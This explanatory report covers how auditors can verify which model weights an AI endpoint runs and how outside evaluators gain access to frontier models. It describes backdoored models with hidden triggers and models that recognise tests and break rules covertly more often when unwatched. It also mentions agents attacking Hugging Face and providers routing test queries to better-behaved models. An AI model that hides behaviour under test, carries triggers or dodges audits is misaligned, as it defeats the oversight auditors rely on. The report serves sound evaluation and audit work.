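Dilution hinders detection much less when the checker knows the random number used to sample each token. If 1% of the tokens come from the altered weights, a mismatch appears once in 500 tokens, so about 1,500 tokens are enough, compared with 1.3 million without the random numbers. If q is the fraction of tokens from the altered weights, the number of samples needed grows as 1/q instead of 1/q², because the checker compares each token with what the original weights would have produced from the same random number and doesn't have to estimate a distribution.

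Rounding still causes an occasional mismatch even when the weights are unchanged, if the random number falls almost exactly on a limit, so a practical test has to tolerate some mismatches. *DiFR* reports catching 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with no extra work for the provider. The checker has to do the recomputation, but checking 1% of the answers should take no more than about 1% of the computing power used to produce all of them, because each check can process the finished text in one pass.

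The endpoint and the checker must sample in exactly the same way, which is hard to ensure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models. When only one token remains after filtering out the unlikely ones, Ollama skips the random draw. A checker that draws a number anyway will be one draw ahead in the random sequence from then on, and will report mismatches at an honest endpoint.

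The method works on ordinary traffic because the checker can choose which answers to check after the provider has given them. If 1% of answers came from other weights and each check were reliable, about 300 randomly chosen answers would be enough to detect the substitution, by the 3/ε rule. But the provider could leave answers out of its records, so some of the sample should come from users who saved their own copies. Unlike a proof, a clean result gives only statistical evidence about the unchecked answers, and others have to trust whoever did the checking.

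### Authentic weights can still be harmful

With a published hash, each of the other three methods can link an answer to a fixed set of weights, but none of them shows that the weights are harmless. Suppose a company publishes the hash of a model that already contains the signature check designed by Goldwasser and colleagues. The hash will match, the hardware will attest to it, and a proof of inference will be valid even for an input that triggers the backdoor. A trusted party who recomputes that answer will get the same result, because their copy also contains the backdoor.

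## What an external audit can certify at each level of access

A customer may want an auditor to certify that an endpoint is unchanged since last month, that it serves a particular published model, that some failure is rarer than a stated rate, or that the model has no hidden trigger. Each row of this table adds one kind of access to those above it. The words after "if" are the assumption that the auditor would have to state in the report:

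| Access | Unchanged since last month | Matches a published model | Failure rarer than a stated rate | No hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | Can show a change but not rule one out, if the noise is the same as last month | Can expose a different model but often misses 8-bit weights, if the auditor knows the endpoint's prompt and settings | Yes, if the prompts are a random sample of real use and the auditor recognises failures | No. A failed search is evidence only if the trigger resembles those the search has found before |
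| Log-probabilities | Can show much smaller changes, if the provider treats test queries like any others | Can show smaller differences, if the trusted copy runs on similar hardware and software | Can extend to rarer failures, if behaviour varies gradually between prompts | No, if the attacker left the scores for all other prompts alone |
| Fine-tuning | Can show some changes that leave every answer the same, if the provider repeats last month's training exactly | Can do the same, if the auditor can repeat the training on a trusted copy | Can bring out abilities the model hides, if the training doesn't create them | No, if the trigger mechanism stays inactive during training |
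| Full weights | Yes, by comparing hashes, if the endpoint runs those weights | Yes, on the same condition | Makes failures easier to find, but the rate still needs random prompts | No, if the attacker used a backdoor that resists inspection |
| Training records | Can explain a change, if the records are complete | Can link the model to a training run, if the records are genuine | Can add failures the developer found, if it recorded them | Can expose poisoned data, if nobody removed it from the records |

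Deeper access helps most with the first two claims. An auditor who sees only answers can at best report that a test found no difference. An auditor who has the weights can compare two files exactly, but still needs attestation, or something like it, to show that the endpoint is running the file they checked. The failure rate depends much more on the choice of prompts than on access.

No level of access lets an auditor certify that a model has no hidden trigger, least of all a newly trained model, which has no trusted original to compare it with.

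### An audit with 100,000 clean answers

An insurer uses a provider's model to answer customers' questions and wants to know how often the model reveals one customer's details to another. The auditor randomly picks 4,000 conversations, each with 25 customer messages, from October's logs. They send each of the 100,000 messages to the endpoint, along with the conversation that preceded it, and find no leaks.

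If the messages were independent, the 3/m rule would give an upper limit of one leak in about 33,000 messages, at 95% confidence. An auditor who used this procedure many times would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this endpoint's leak rate is below the limit also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

The simple limit is too low because messages in the same conversation tend to go wrong together. With a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction for related prompts leaves the equivalent of 29,400 independent messages and raises the limit to one in 9,800. If the auditor's grading software catches only 80% of leaks, the limit becomes one in 7,900. An insurer that handles 50,000 messages a day could therefore have six leaks a day even if the audit found none in 100,000 answers.

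A single leak in the sample would have raised the limit to about one in 5,000. The provider might then ask for another audit. If the true rate equals the limit for a clean audit, each audit has a 5% chance of finding no leaks, so ten audits have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean report. The report should therefore list all earlier audits.

The same answers give weak evidence that the model is unchanged. If the model referred the customer to a human in 20% of its answers in the same audit last month, comparing the two months would probably detect a shift in that share of just over one percentage point or more. A few dozen log-probabilities or border inputs would detect a much smaller change in the weights for far less money.

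The audit has almost no bearing on a hidden trigger. If the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of a trigger that one message in a billion would set off, they should now lower that to 4.9995%. They could reasonably write:

> The auditor replayed 4,000 randomly chosen conversations from October, containing 100,000 customer messages, and found no leaks. Allowing for related messages and for leaks that the grading software misses, the auditor estimates with 95% confidence that fewer than one message in 7,900 causes a leak. The estimate applies to messages like October's and to the model that answered the auditor, and it does not rule out a secret trigger.

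This finding may soon be out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that changes to a model or its software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with automated monitoring to detect when that happens. The two surveys of live endpoints described earlier found about 0.86 and 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random, the chance of at least one within six months is 35% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher rate.

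### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. It doesn't spell out what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels and match each to a phrase in the Code:

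| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | Step-changes in capability, or decisions that depend on the evaluation |

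The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, rather than for detecting tampering. An auditor with AL1 access would be in the first row of the earlier table, able to estimate a failure rate but not to certify which weights produced the answers. The other levels fit the table less neatly, partly because Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access.

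The main argument for deeper access is that evaluators with little access miss dangers. Evaluators who have access to a model's activations can attack it more effectively than those who can only query it, and details of its safeguards help them decide where to look. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators have more context and can rerun doubtful tests.

What an audit can certify also depends on how much time the auditor has. At ten queries a second, the insurer's auditor would need less than three hours to send 100,000 messages, but designing new tests and fixing faulty ones takes much longer. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 working days.

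Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how much a reader has to take on trust, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

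That seriously limits the claim about hidden triggers. If the suspected attacker is an outside supplier, the company has good reason to help the auditor find the backdoor. But if the company itself may have planted it, the auditor can't trust the company's records or its account of the training without verifying them, and the audit would need something like AAL-4.

Audits of the whole company may still find evidence that no examination of the model could. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to review governance records and computing use. An unexplained training run in those records could be a better clue to tampering than anything in the model's answers.

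### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave differently when they classify a conversation as a test, which makes it harder to interpret a test that finds no misbehavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that edited the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers couldn't have run this experiment.

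Reading the chain of thought isn't always enough either. Anthropic found unspoken signs in the activations of its model Mythos Preview that the model recognised a test 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes that outsiders should normally get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used.

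Under the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators already includes activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Apollo Research suggests that official guidelines could define "state of the art" access for outside evaluators too. Apollo would include white-box methods, while Charnock and colleagues equate the phrase with grey-box access. The definition chosen could decide whether a company that has signed the Code has to offer outsiders more than log-probabilities and similar extras.

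Apollo Research goes further and says that evaluators must assume test recognition is always present and always affects black-box results. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show that the effect is always large. Test recognition matters less for the insurer's audit, which replays real conversations, because GPT-5.2 rarely classified such conversations as tests in OpenAI's study. The argument is strongest for behaviour that is too rare or dangerous to appear in ordinary logs, such as sabotage of a company's own safety systems, because evaluators usually have to invent a situation to test for it. Apollo Research performs such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in wider access.

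### The case against sharing the weights

Sharing access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's architecture, as in the attacks on the final layer. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learn how to get around those filters. Those who work for several developers may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Even where leaks are unlikely, supervising evaluators takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

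Attackers may target evaluators too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Updates* that it had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen key.

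Apollo Research expects activations to give a signal that is harder to suppress through training than a model's answers. That may be true of models from ordinary training, but in AuditBench, tools that read or modified activations made the investigator slightly less successful on the hardest models to audit. Some backdoors may also resist inspection of the weights, though this limit is so far mostly theoretical. Access to the weights would therefore give an auditor more information, but might not make the search much more successful.

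The security objection has better answers than the interpretability objection, because an evaluator can use a model's internals without getting a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders run some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the company's servers. They also list safeguards from other industries, such as document rooms on company premises, accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an auditor opens, and access limited to what each auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues add that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly.

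With these safeguards, the auditor must again take on trust some of what deeper access was meant to let them check. If the company runs the auditor's tool and returns the results, the auditor can't be sure they came from the right weights. If an AI system summarises the documents, the auditor has to trust the summary. Secure hardware could help with the first problem by attesting to which weights the tool examined. But Charnock and colleagues think that secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that keep the underlying data secret) probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

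Evaluators also have secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of private test questions. A provider who learned them could train the model to answer them well, or send those queries to a better-behaved model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for ways to run remote evaluations that protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR.

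Developers could avoid the question of access by publishing more, but some of the relevant information would help their competitors or people who want to misuse the model. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer of training records could solve this by examining the sensitive material and reporting only the conclusion. It concedes that outsiders can't know a training run as well as the developer does, but thinks they can make up for this by specialising in how models come to deceive their developers and applying that expertise at several companies.

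### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it.

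For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, but kept the right to approve what METR could disclose. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

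Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers the removals justified.

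Readers of an external audit may still have to take its conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but the terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

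METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announces pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. METR will have access to saved checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

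According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, from training through to internal use. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

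Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about that model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

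Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, similarly objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

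Outside evaluators now have a much better chance of finding problems that arise in training, but the models they examine may still differ from the ones customers use through public endpoints. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute. A developer could add the claim that its public endpoint runs the weights the evaluators examined, and support it with a hash and attestation.
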